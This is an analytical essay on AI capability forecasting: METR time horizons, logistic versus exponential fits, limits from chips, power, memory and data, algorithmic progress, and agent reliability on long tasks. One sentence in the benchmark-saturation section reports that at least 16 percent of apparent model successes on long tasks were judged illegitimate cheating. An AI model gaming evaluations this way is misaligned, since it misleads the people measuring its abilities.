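Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours. METR's older tasks can't measure much beyond that, so it assesses later models partly by comparing them with other models. In June, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5 as a roughly on-trend advance. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 and found it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. According to Newsroom America, results on the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November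 also show exponential growth where a program can check the answer.

Epoch AI estimates that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The faster trend began with OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 137. At that rate, the record would reach 165 after two years. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Fable 5.1 scored 164. The two-point lead means little, since the 90 percent interval for o1-mini alone is five points wide, but the rise of almost thirty points since o1-mini is much larger than the measurement uncertainty.

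The two measures agree closely. If five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, a rise of 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 130 days. However, the measures are not independent evidence, because the five-point conversion comes from comparing them.

### A logistic curve with its midpoint in 2025

The case for levelling off comes from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 models, each among the best of its time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where the horizon gains the most minutes per month, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had reported that a logistic fit would put this point far in the future.

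METR fits a line to the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, so the two methods weight errors differently. Suppose a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of 8 minutes instead of the measured 4, and GPT-5 a horizon of 150 minutes instead of 137. The squared errors in minutes are 16 and 169, so an error of about a tenth on GPT-5 counts roughly ten times as much as a twofold error on GPT-4. If the errors are measured in logarithms before squaring, the GPT-4 error counts almost sixty times as much as the GPT-5 error.

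A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last year or so of models. During that year the horizon, plotted in minutes, rose in nearly a straight line, like the middle of a logistic curve. Plotting in minutes is reasonable for seeing how many more minutes of work a model can take on, but a logarithmic scale is the natural choice for checking whether growth is exponential.

Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their logistic and 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. METR's curve was bound to do worse on a measure it wasn't fitted to, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They also judged every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

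### What later models did to the curve

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, here 6 June 2025, so the readings around that date give a good idea of the ceiling. OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a time horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, reached 1 hour 50 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Half the ceiling is then about 1 hour 40 minutes, and the ceiling about 3 hours 20 minutes. If the curve also passes through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, it must have doubled about every eleven weeks early on.

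The table compares this rough reconstruction with METR's measurements. Ge and colleagues had the first three models when they fitted their curve but did not use the last two.

| Model | Released | Measured horizon | Reconstructed logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Under 30 seconds |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | About 1 h 20 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | About 2 h 5 min |
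| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | About 2 h 45 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h | About 3 h |

The curve is wrong about GPT-4 by a factor of at least eight, which costs it next to nothing in minutes.

Opus 4.5 was already above the ceiling of 3 hours 20 minutes, but its interval reached down to 1 hour 49 minutes, so the result could have been chance. The result for Opus 4.6 is harder to dismiss. METR published it on 20 February, eleven days after the date on the preprint. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the lower end is well above the ceiling. METR had since enlarged its task suite, so the comparison isn't exact. ErnestScribbler calculates that a large systematic error in the human timings could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that would still leave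 the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 above five hours.

The simple logistic, as fitted, was therefore wrong, though growth may still level off at a higher ceiling. Ge and colleagues had said that they were showing how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not offering their own, and that the competing curves should be judged by how well they predicted new data.

The exponential forecasts were also too low. METR's original trend, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months, gives a little over four hours for February 2026 when extended from GPT-5. In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gave a central estimate of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would stay below about 15. Within weeks Opus 4.6 was halfway to 24 hours, and she concluded that her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative.

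### Base and reasoning abilities multiplied together

The second model in the paper survives this test better, because it has a reason for the growth of 2025. Ge and colleagues treat reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies what a model could do without it:

horizon = g × base × (1 + c × reasoning)

Here g and c are constants. The reasoning term is zero for models that don't use reasoning. Base and reasoning ability each follow a separate logistic curve over time. In the fit, the base curve reaches its midpoint on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

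Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. Before the first midpoint, every factor is growing exponentially, so the product grows at the sum of their rates. Each time a factor passes its midpoint, its contribution to growth fades, and after the last one growth stops. The product is an envelope curve, except that the number of successor curves is fixed in advance. They acknowledge that the model will always produce a plateau unless a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is added by hand. The horizon data can't establish whether to expect such a breakthrough.

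The model does make a testable prediction, however. In the model, on 6 June 2026 reasoning was halfway through its growth and base ability was eighteen months past its own halfway point. The horizon could therefore rise less than fourfold after that date, and probably not much more than twofold. If it kept doubling every 129 days, it would have doubled once by mid-October 2026 and would double again in February 2027. The continued growth that METR found in the autumn counts somewhat against the model, but telling one doubling from two at this level would require a more precise test than METR's old suite.

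### Evidence that progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares curves by how well they predict data not used to fit them. The researchers used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, they fitted eight curves to the early models' results and predicted the later ones, then added one observation to the early group and repeated the process. The main score was the average error on models up to six months ahead.

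On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The result held both for record-breaking models alone and for every main release from the three largest American developers, with or without a correction for more frequent releases.

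WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. It gives a model only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not recently trained models for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI cautions that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

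This is better evidence than a fit to known data, but it addresses a slightly different question. None of the eight curves had a ceiling, as a logistic curve does, though two allowed the slope to change in either direction, so a marked slowdown could have shown up. Several accelerating curves also did about as well as the pair of lines, and they imply very different futures. A hyperbolic curve, for example, reaches infinity on a definite date.

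Ge and colleagues agree with Epoch AI about much of the past, and both attribute the fast growth since late 2024 to reasoning. They disagree about what the data imply for future growth. Ge and colleagues expect reasoning to level off, as base ability did.

Anthropic's unreleased models suggest a further acceleration since then. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) finds that capabilities there are advancing at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) finds that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fits the published chart quite well.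 Outsiders can't easily choose between the two readings, but growth speeds up in both.

### Why the curves can't settle it

Some algebra shows how little a young logistic differs from an exponential. Let h be the horizon on a logistic curve with ceiling K, and let E be the exponential that matches its early part. Then

h / E = 1 − h / K

At 10 percent of its ceiling, a logistic curve is only 10 percent below the exponential it follows early on. If the true ceiling were 120 hours, Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, would be at that point, and exponential growth would have put it at 13 hours 20 minutes. Its measured interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, contains both values.

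The growth rate falls by the same percentage as the gap. The table shows how this would affect a trend that began with a doubling time of 129 days.

| Share of ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Current doubling time | Time until the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 130 days | 28 months |
| 10% | 10% | 143 days | 13 months |
| 25% | 25% | 172 days | 7 months |
| 50% | 50% | 258 days | None |

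A doubling time of 143 days is well within METR's interval of 104 to 158 days. Even at the midpoint, when the horizon is half of what the exponential predicts, a single model might not reveal the difference, though several in a row would. The bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, for example, is 56 percent below its central estimate. METR notes that errors are partly shared between models, which makes comparisons among them somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. But refitting the exponential after each release tilts it towards the new points and hides part of the gap.

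So the absence of a visible bend in the trend is good evidence that the models have not already reached a ceiling, but only weak evidence that there isn't one a few doublings away. Saying more about the coming years requires knowing what drives the trend and how long those drivers can last.

### When the test runs out before the model does

Benchmark scores can level off because models have stopped improving or because the test has no harder tasks left. Benchmarks typically become saturated within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The tasks that models still fail usually show which has happened. If models have stopped improving, the test will still contain tasks that skilled people can do but successive new models fail, whereas an exhausted test will have hardly any.

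METR's suite has been running out of hard tasks. Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't in order to place it. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which is why its interval is so wide. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR researcher David Rein. In June, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but could not get one. The model solved several tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. It still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about what to measure.

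With so few long tasks, small details change the estimated horizon. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose estimated horizon in early 2025 was 59 minutes even though it succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours. The estimate was lower because the model had failed every task between two and four hours. Cheating, by contrast, raises the estimate. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

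Harder tests are expensive because they require many hours of specialist work. Timing two people on each of fifty new 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours, not counting failed attempts. Measurements may therefore be lacking just when forecasters most want to know whether the trend is changing.

Tests of judgement still leave models plenty of room to improve. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. Yet they rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models are weak at this work but improving, so they don't appear to have levelled off. Two ratings a year apart aren't enough to estimate a growth rate, however, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Progress on everyday work may also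 be slower than the charts imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the horizon OpenAI measured on its own internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart.

### Whether the units mean anything

A deeper objection is that these charts have no natural scale for the vertical axis. Lewis compares benchmark scores to a funhouse mirror, because a small rise in score may reflect a huge gain in ability, or a large rise a small gain. Progress across the same models can look exponential when measured in hours, linear in index points and S-shaped in the share of tasks solved on any one benchmark.

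Human working time is easier to interpret than index points, but it measures how difficult tasks are for people. METR mentions that, on a benchmark of paid freelance programming, OpenAI found no correlation between a model's chance of success and the price of a task, which should be a fair proxy for hours of work. METR also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. The index has a similar problem, since a single total hides different strengths. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, below the 167 of the lower-ranked Fable 5.1.

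The flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes also distorts the trend. Their curve, which allows for it, predicted held-out results better than a straight line did. GPT-4 was at 4 minutes in 2023, so some of the growth over the next year and a half was in a range where tasks hardly got harder as they got longer. Growth since then has been on the steeper part of the curve. Measured by difficulty, the early trend was slower than it looked, so the recent speed-up is larger.

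The objection is strong against claims about exactly how fast AI is improving, and against predictions of a plateau or an explosion based on the curvature of a trend line. It is weaker against the finding that new models keep solving tasks that older ones could not. Stretching or squeezing the axis can turn an exponential into a straight line or a logistic curve, but it can't reverse the order of two models or make a halt look like progress.

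## Limits on computing power, electricity, data and training methods

The computing power used to train a frontier language model has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* puts the fastest growth in mobile phone adoption at twofold a year and in genome sequencing at 3.3-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that five more years at the present rate would multiply the computing power used in training runs by about 3,000. That would take a great deal of money, chips, electricity and data. Most of the limits on these are costs or engineering problems, so the dates when they would slow growth will change if prices or designs do. Many of the estimates come from Epoch AI, so they are not independent checks on one another.

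The length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training computing power since 2018. A run of more than about nine months makes little sense, because a rival could start later with better chips and methods and overtake it. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach that length around 2027, but they may stop getting longer before then. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites recent reports that suggest runs have settled at about two months. If runs stop getting longer, the computing power used for training will grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers add chips faster.

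### Money and chips

Revenue has so far kept up with spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion a year in January 2026 to $105 billion in August. If it tripled every year, it would match the size of the present world economy in about six years. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success, funding can't sustain the present pace of growth in pre-training beyond about 2029, and that repeating this decade's growth would then take until about 2050.

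The supply of chips leads to a similar date. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Their computing power was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold, so they could expand partly by taking a larger share. If a share s belongs to companies growing by a factor g a year, and the total grows by a factor G, they will have everything after

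ln(1/s) / ln(g/G)

years. With s at 20 percent, g at 4 and G at 3, that is 5.6 years, or the middle of 2031. Sales of new AI chips now grow only 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. With G at 2.5, the date moves up to the middle of 2029.

After that, the two companies could grow only as fast as the chip industry. Performance per dollar has lately improved by 49 percent a year, so for computing power to grow fourfold a year, spending on chips and data centres would have to rise 2.7-fold (4/1.49) a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, more than 15 percent of today's world economy. Epoch AI concludes that computing power at the frontier will have to grow more slowly unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. It does not expect growth to halt suddenly, because even flat spending would add chips every year.

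Construction times may slow the growth of computing power earlier. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year between planning a project and seeing its results. Renting chips takes almost no time, but a data centre takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory four to five. Investors who want to see a return from one step before they pay for the next therefore wait longer each time. On this reasoning, a company would first have a trillion dollars' worth of chips around 2035 instead of 2030. Spending doesn't show this slowdown yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth in Anthropic's spending at fourfold a year and in OpenAI's at threefold.

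### Electricity

The largest training runs already draw more than 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI projects that they will draw about 10 gigawatts by 2030. Only the largest power plants produce that much. Developers can reduce the power needed at any one site by spreading a run over several, as Google did for its Gemini Ultra model.

Total electricity supply is a harder limit. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* compares the capacity of AI data centres in late 2025 to the peak demand of New York State, which is about 30 gigawatts. If the world's AI computing power keeps tripling each year and its energy efficiency keeps improving by 40 percent a year, power demand will grow by a factor of 3/1.4, or about 2.14, each year and reach about 1,350 gigawatts at the end of 2030. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that all data centres together will use 950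 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts and around 3 percent of world demand. On the present trend, AI alone would need more than a third of the world's electricity.

Actual consumption has grown more slowly than this calculation implies. AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to IEA figures in Enlit. Growth may have been slower because many of the new chips had yet to be switched on. But even at 50 percent growth a year, AI would use about 230 gigawatts in 2030, twice the IEA's figure for all data centres. The tripling of computing power will therefore almost certainly end before 2030, unless chip efficiency improves much faster than it has so far.

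Building more power plants takes time, though no physical law prevents it. Arshad (2026), in *A 'mismatch in timing'*, puts annual growth at 19 percent for data centre demand and 2 percent for the grid. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) describes how developers who can't wait for a grid connection plan their own gas plants. These plants produce more emissions, but the richest customers can use them to get round a slow grid for a while.

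### Memory and the links between chips

In late 2024 the chip industry was short of advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity during 2025, and then memory ran short. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four main American designers of AI chips nearly tripled their spending on memory in 2025, to around $31 billion, and that the shortage should last through 2027. Those four companies used only about 11 percent of the most advanced processor wafers, so they could still outbid phone makers for more.

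A chip can do arithmetic only as quickly as it receives numbers from memory. In slides for a Stanford talk, the computer scientist John Hennessy says he expects memory to fall further behind the old Moore's law trend than other parts. He adds that the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips delivers more data at a time but doesn't shorten the wait before data starts arriving. Better system design can compensate for some of this. By Epoch AI's index, which accounts for memory and communication, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

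Communication between chips also limits training. A training run consists of many steps, which can't overlap because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Developers can divide a step among more chips, but those chips have to exchange results before the next step begins. With enough chips, the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic. Developers can also process more text in each step and take fewer steps, but beyond a certain point the extra text improves the model very little.

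According to the Longterm Wiki's summary of Epoch AI's analysis, training runs on current hardware become inefficient beyond about 2 × 10^28 operations. At about 2 × 10^31, they reach a "latency wall", where extra chips no longer help. *AI in 2030* extrapolates the trend to a run of 10^29 operations in 2030. With fivefold annual growth, runs would become inefficient around 2029 and reach the wall around 2033. The speed of light contributes to the delay in communication between chips, but light crosses a large building in about a millionth of a second. Much of the remaining delay comes from switches and software, which engineers can improve.

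### Human-written text

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI estimates that there are between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens of public text written by people, and that training datasets grow 2.7-fold a year. The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3, a model it released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. Datasets growing from this size at that rate would reach the lower end of the estimate in spring 2026 and the upper end in the second half of 2028.

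The limit on training data is close, but there are several ways around it. Images, audio and video might enlarge the stock tenfold, which would last another 2.3 years if datasets kept growing at the old rate. Models can also write their own training material. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing around 100 billion tokens a day, which over a year is about the size of the Qwen3 dataset. Such text is most useful where a computer can check it, such as a program that has to pass tests. In other fields a model has to judge another model's work, and nobody knows how far text checked this way can replace new human writing.

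| Input | Growth per year | Limit | When they meet | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power | 4-fold, against 2.5- to 3-fold for the world | All AI chips | 2029–2031 | Cost |
| Power for AI data centres | 1.5- to 2.1-fold | 108 GW, projected for all data centres in 2030 | 2027–2029 | Cost and construction time |
| Memory for AI chips | Spending up nearly 3-fold in 2025 | Output of three manufacturers | Already met, until after 2027 | Factory capacity |
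| Operations in the largest run | 5-fold | 2 × 10^28, then 2 × 10^31 | 2029, then 2033 | Mostly engineering |
| Human-written text | 2.7-fold | 10^14 to 10^15 tokens | 2026–2028 | Fixed stock |

### The thermodynamic minimum

Physics leaves a great deal of room for more efficient chips. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

kT ln 2

of heat, or about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. By the specifications given earlier, Nvidia's B200 uses 4.4 × 10^−13 joules for each operation, about 150 million times Landauer's minimum. The comparison is a little unfair, since multiplying two 16-bit numbers involves many bits. If each operation erases a thousand, the gap is still about 150,000-fold, and closing it at 40 percent a year would take 35 years.

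A working computer can't get near that minimum, however. If a bit is held in place by an energy E, heat flips it with a probability of roughly exp(−E/kT). When E is kT ln 2, the probability is one half and the bit is useless. Reducing the probability to one in 10^20 takes 66 times as much energy. Chips also use much of their energy moving numbers along wires, and the voltage on those wires can't fall much further because of the leakage that ended Dennard scaling. Reversible circuits, which avoid erasing bits, could in principle go below Landauer's minimum, but nobody makes a competitive chip that way.

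Like Drexler's calculations, the gap therefore shows room for improvement without supplying a design. A theoretical study that Epoch AI cites finds that AI hardware could improve by at least another factor of 50, which would take about twelve years at 40 percent a year.

### Pre-training and the wall of 2024

Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by pre-training them to predict the next token in ever more text. The scaling law given earlier has diminishing returns built in. Suppose a and b are both 0.3 and developers divide extra computing power evenly between a larger model and more text. The part of the error that training can remove then falls in proportion to

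C^(−0.15)

where C is the computing power. Halving it takes about 100 times as much, which is nearly three years of growth at the present rate. Halving it again takes another hundredfold increase.

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Many commentators concluded that AI progress had stalled. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and replaced it with a cheaper model in its service for developers that July.

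The reports were largely right about pre-training but a poor guide to AI progress as a whole. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models in September 2024, two months before the reports appeared. As in DNA sequencing, the new method was already on sale while people were still extrapolating from the old one. Reasoning models then improved faster than their predecessors on both main measures of capability, as the previous section described.

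Daniel Kokotajlo, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), says deep learning has overcome every obstacle it has met. That is a fair summary of the past ten years, but it can't show that deep learning will overcome the next one. Kokotajlo thinks two limitations may be real: models don't keep learning after training, and they need far more data than people do.

Forecasts from scaling have also failed to predict some progress. *AI in 2030*, written in 2025, cites proving a substantial new theorem without help as a task on which models hadn't yet improved much. According to Ball's essay on mathematics, a mathematician had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis by November 2026. Extending a benchmark trend gives a rough minimum for what models will be able to do, but it reveals little about tasks on which they still score zero.

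### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. The method needs little human text, so it can get around the data limit of older training methods. *AI in 2030* estimates that for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1, tens of millions of tokens of human-provided data led to trillions of generated tokens.

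More computing power improves the results here too, but again at a diminishing rate. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, it published a chart on which scores in a mathematics contest rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Each equal gain therefore required several times more computing power than the one before.

Reinforcement learning could grow very quickly at first because it started small. If it takes 1 percent of a developer's training budget, raising its share to half increases it fiftyfold. Once its share stops rising, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already describing such a shift, and some reports expected training after the pre-training stage to match pre-training soon. Part of the fast progress since 2024 may therefore have come from a reallocation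 that developers can make only once.

*Slowdown After 2028* also raises the possibility that reasoning training mostly brings out abilities the pre-trained model already has. Epoch AI mentions early evidence from Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that a base model given enough attempts solved at least as many problems as its reasoning-trained version. If so, reinforcement learning would make models reliable at things they could already do occasionally, and pre-training would limit how far it could improve them. The proofs of 2026 suggest that this limit, if it exists, is high. Reinforcement learning may also have needed better pre-training to work at all, since there is nothing to reward if a model never solves a problem.

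### More computation at the time of use

Developers can also let a model spend more computing power on each question, by reasoning for longer or making several attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, 1,000 attempts give it a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once, and another 1,000 raise that only to 86 percent. Repetition also helps only if a person or program can pick out the right answer, which is easy for a formal proof but hard for a business plan.

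Developers train each model once, but they run this extra computation every time somebody asks a question. They can increase one to reduce the other. Epoch AI estimates that using ten times more computation in training cuts the computation needed to answer questions roughly tenfold. A company that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for answering questions could get the same results with 10 units for each, about a fifth of the total computation. This trade-off gives developers a reason to keep expanding both.

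It is hard to say how much this method has added by itself. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and the use of more computation to run models all arrived within the same few months, so the acceleration since 2024 reflects all of them. Running models with more computation also draws on the same scarce chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world could supply was growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grew about tenfold. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose around 30 percent in the first months of 2026, which suggests the shortage had already begun.

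### How much comes from better algorithms

Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power, but estimates of the rate of improvement vary widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds an improvement of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. Ho and colleagues estimate sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes better data and post-training, and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* instead measures how quickly later developers can match an ability already reached.

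*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that look more consistent, at about three- to fourfold a year, but measure different things. One, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), concerns the cost of running a model. That cost falls five- to tenfold a year in total, with about threefold coming from algorithms. Another concerns the computing power needed to train a model.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested where gains in training efficiency come from. An earlier study had estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team trained small models with and without individual improvements and compared the computing power each needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than half. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a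 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement from combining them was only 7.9-fold.

Larger models benefited more. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM after 2017. Suppose the removable error falls as C^(−α) with the old design and as C^(−β) with the new one, where β is larger. To match the new design at computing power C, the old one needs more by a factor of

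C^(β/α − 1)

which grows with C. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage rose from 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, or about 2.6 times for every tenfold increase. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the progress they could reconstruct, measured in logarithms, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and data, both of which save more at larger scale.

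If that is right, much of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress comes from building larger models, and it would slow down whenever the supply of chips did. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the team extrapolated the results to 10^23. The experiments also left out most improvements in data, which Epoch AI thinks account for most of the gains. One of its examples is DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one and kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of the computing power. Even this saving depends partly on scale, because someone had to train the larger model first.

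Recent progress is hard to explain by scale alone. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. According to a summary by Globaia, METR's assessment of Anthropic found that progress there was running at about twice its earlier pace and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research.

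## Errors on long tasks, and the gap between tests and paid work

A machine that performs each step well can still fail at the whole job. Molecular manufacturing has not solved this problem, because even a 93 percent yield per placement is far too low for a long sequence without repairs. Errors accumulate in a similar way for AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through tasks on their own. Their best-known score, the 50 percent time horizon, is the length of task at which they fail half the time, a failure rate few employers would accept.

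### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple model described METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

(1/2)^(t/T)

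where T is the 50 percent horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of getting through Monday's work has one chance in four of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The task length at which success has fallen to p is

T × ln p / ln 0.5

For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours, this gives an 80 percent horizon of about 3.2 hours, a 99 percent horizon of about nine minutes, and a 99.9 percent horizon of less than a minute. Ord calculated that if horizons doubled every seven months, the 99 percent horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50 percent horizon did. At the newer pace of one doubling every 129 days, the lag would be a little over two years.

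Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that agents failed at long tasks because these consist of many steps that must all succeed, and because agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

### METR's 50 and 80 percent horizons

Newer models do worse at the 80 percent level than a constant failure rate predicts. The table's 2025–26 horizons come from Metavert, which copied them from METR's data file, and its horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord.

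| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 h | 49 min | 95 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 h | 66 min | 114 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 h | 70 min | 232 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 h | 90 min | 124 min |
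| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 h | 54 min | 110 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 h | 186 min | 336 min |

The uncertainty is large enough that most of these models could individually have a constant failure rate, but all seven deviate from the prediction in the same direction. METR also derives both horizons from one fitted curve, so the 80 percent figures are not a separate measurement.

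The gap between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons shows no sign of closing. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80 percent horizon doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50 percent horizon. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the early Mythos Preview, the 50 percent horizon grew about 18-fold and the 80 percent horizon about 12-fold.

Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added one parameter, k, to the formula:

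(1/2)^((t/T)^k)

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant. When k is below 1, the rate falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found values around 0.6 for AI models, with little change over the years, and about 0.37 for people. METR's S-shaped curve fits the data slightly better still. For an agent with a ten-hour horizon, the three formulas give very different answers away from the 50 percent point. (The last column uses the slope of 0.6 from the earlier worked example.)

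| | Constant rate | k = 0.6 | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3.2 h | 1.5 h | 2.0 h |
| 90% horizon | 1.5 h | 26 min | 47 min |
| 99% horizon | 9 min | 31 s | 3 min |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 23% |

Ord reports an even wider disagreement at 99 percent reliability, where Hamilton's formula gives a horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's. Much useful work needs that level of reliability, but he calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

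### Whether agents recover from mistakes

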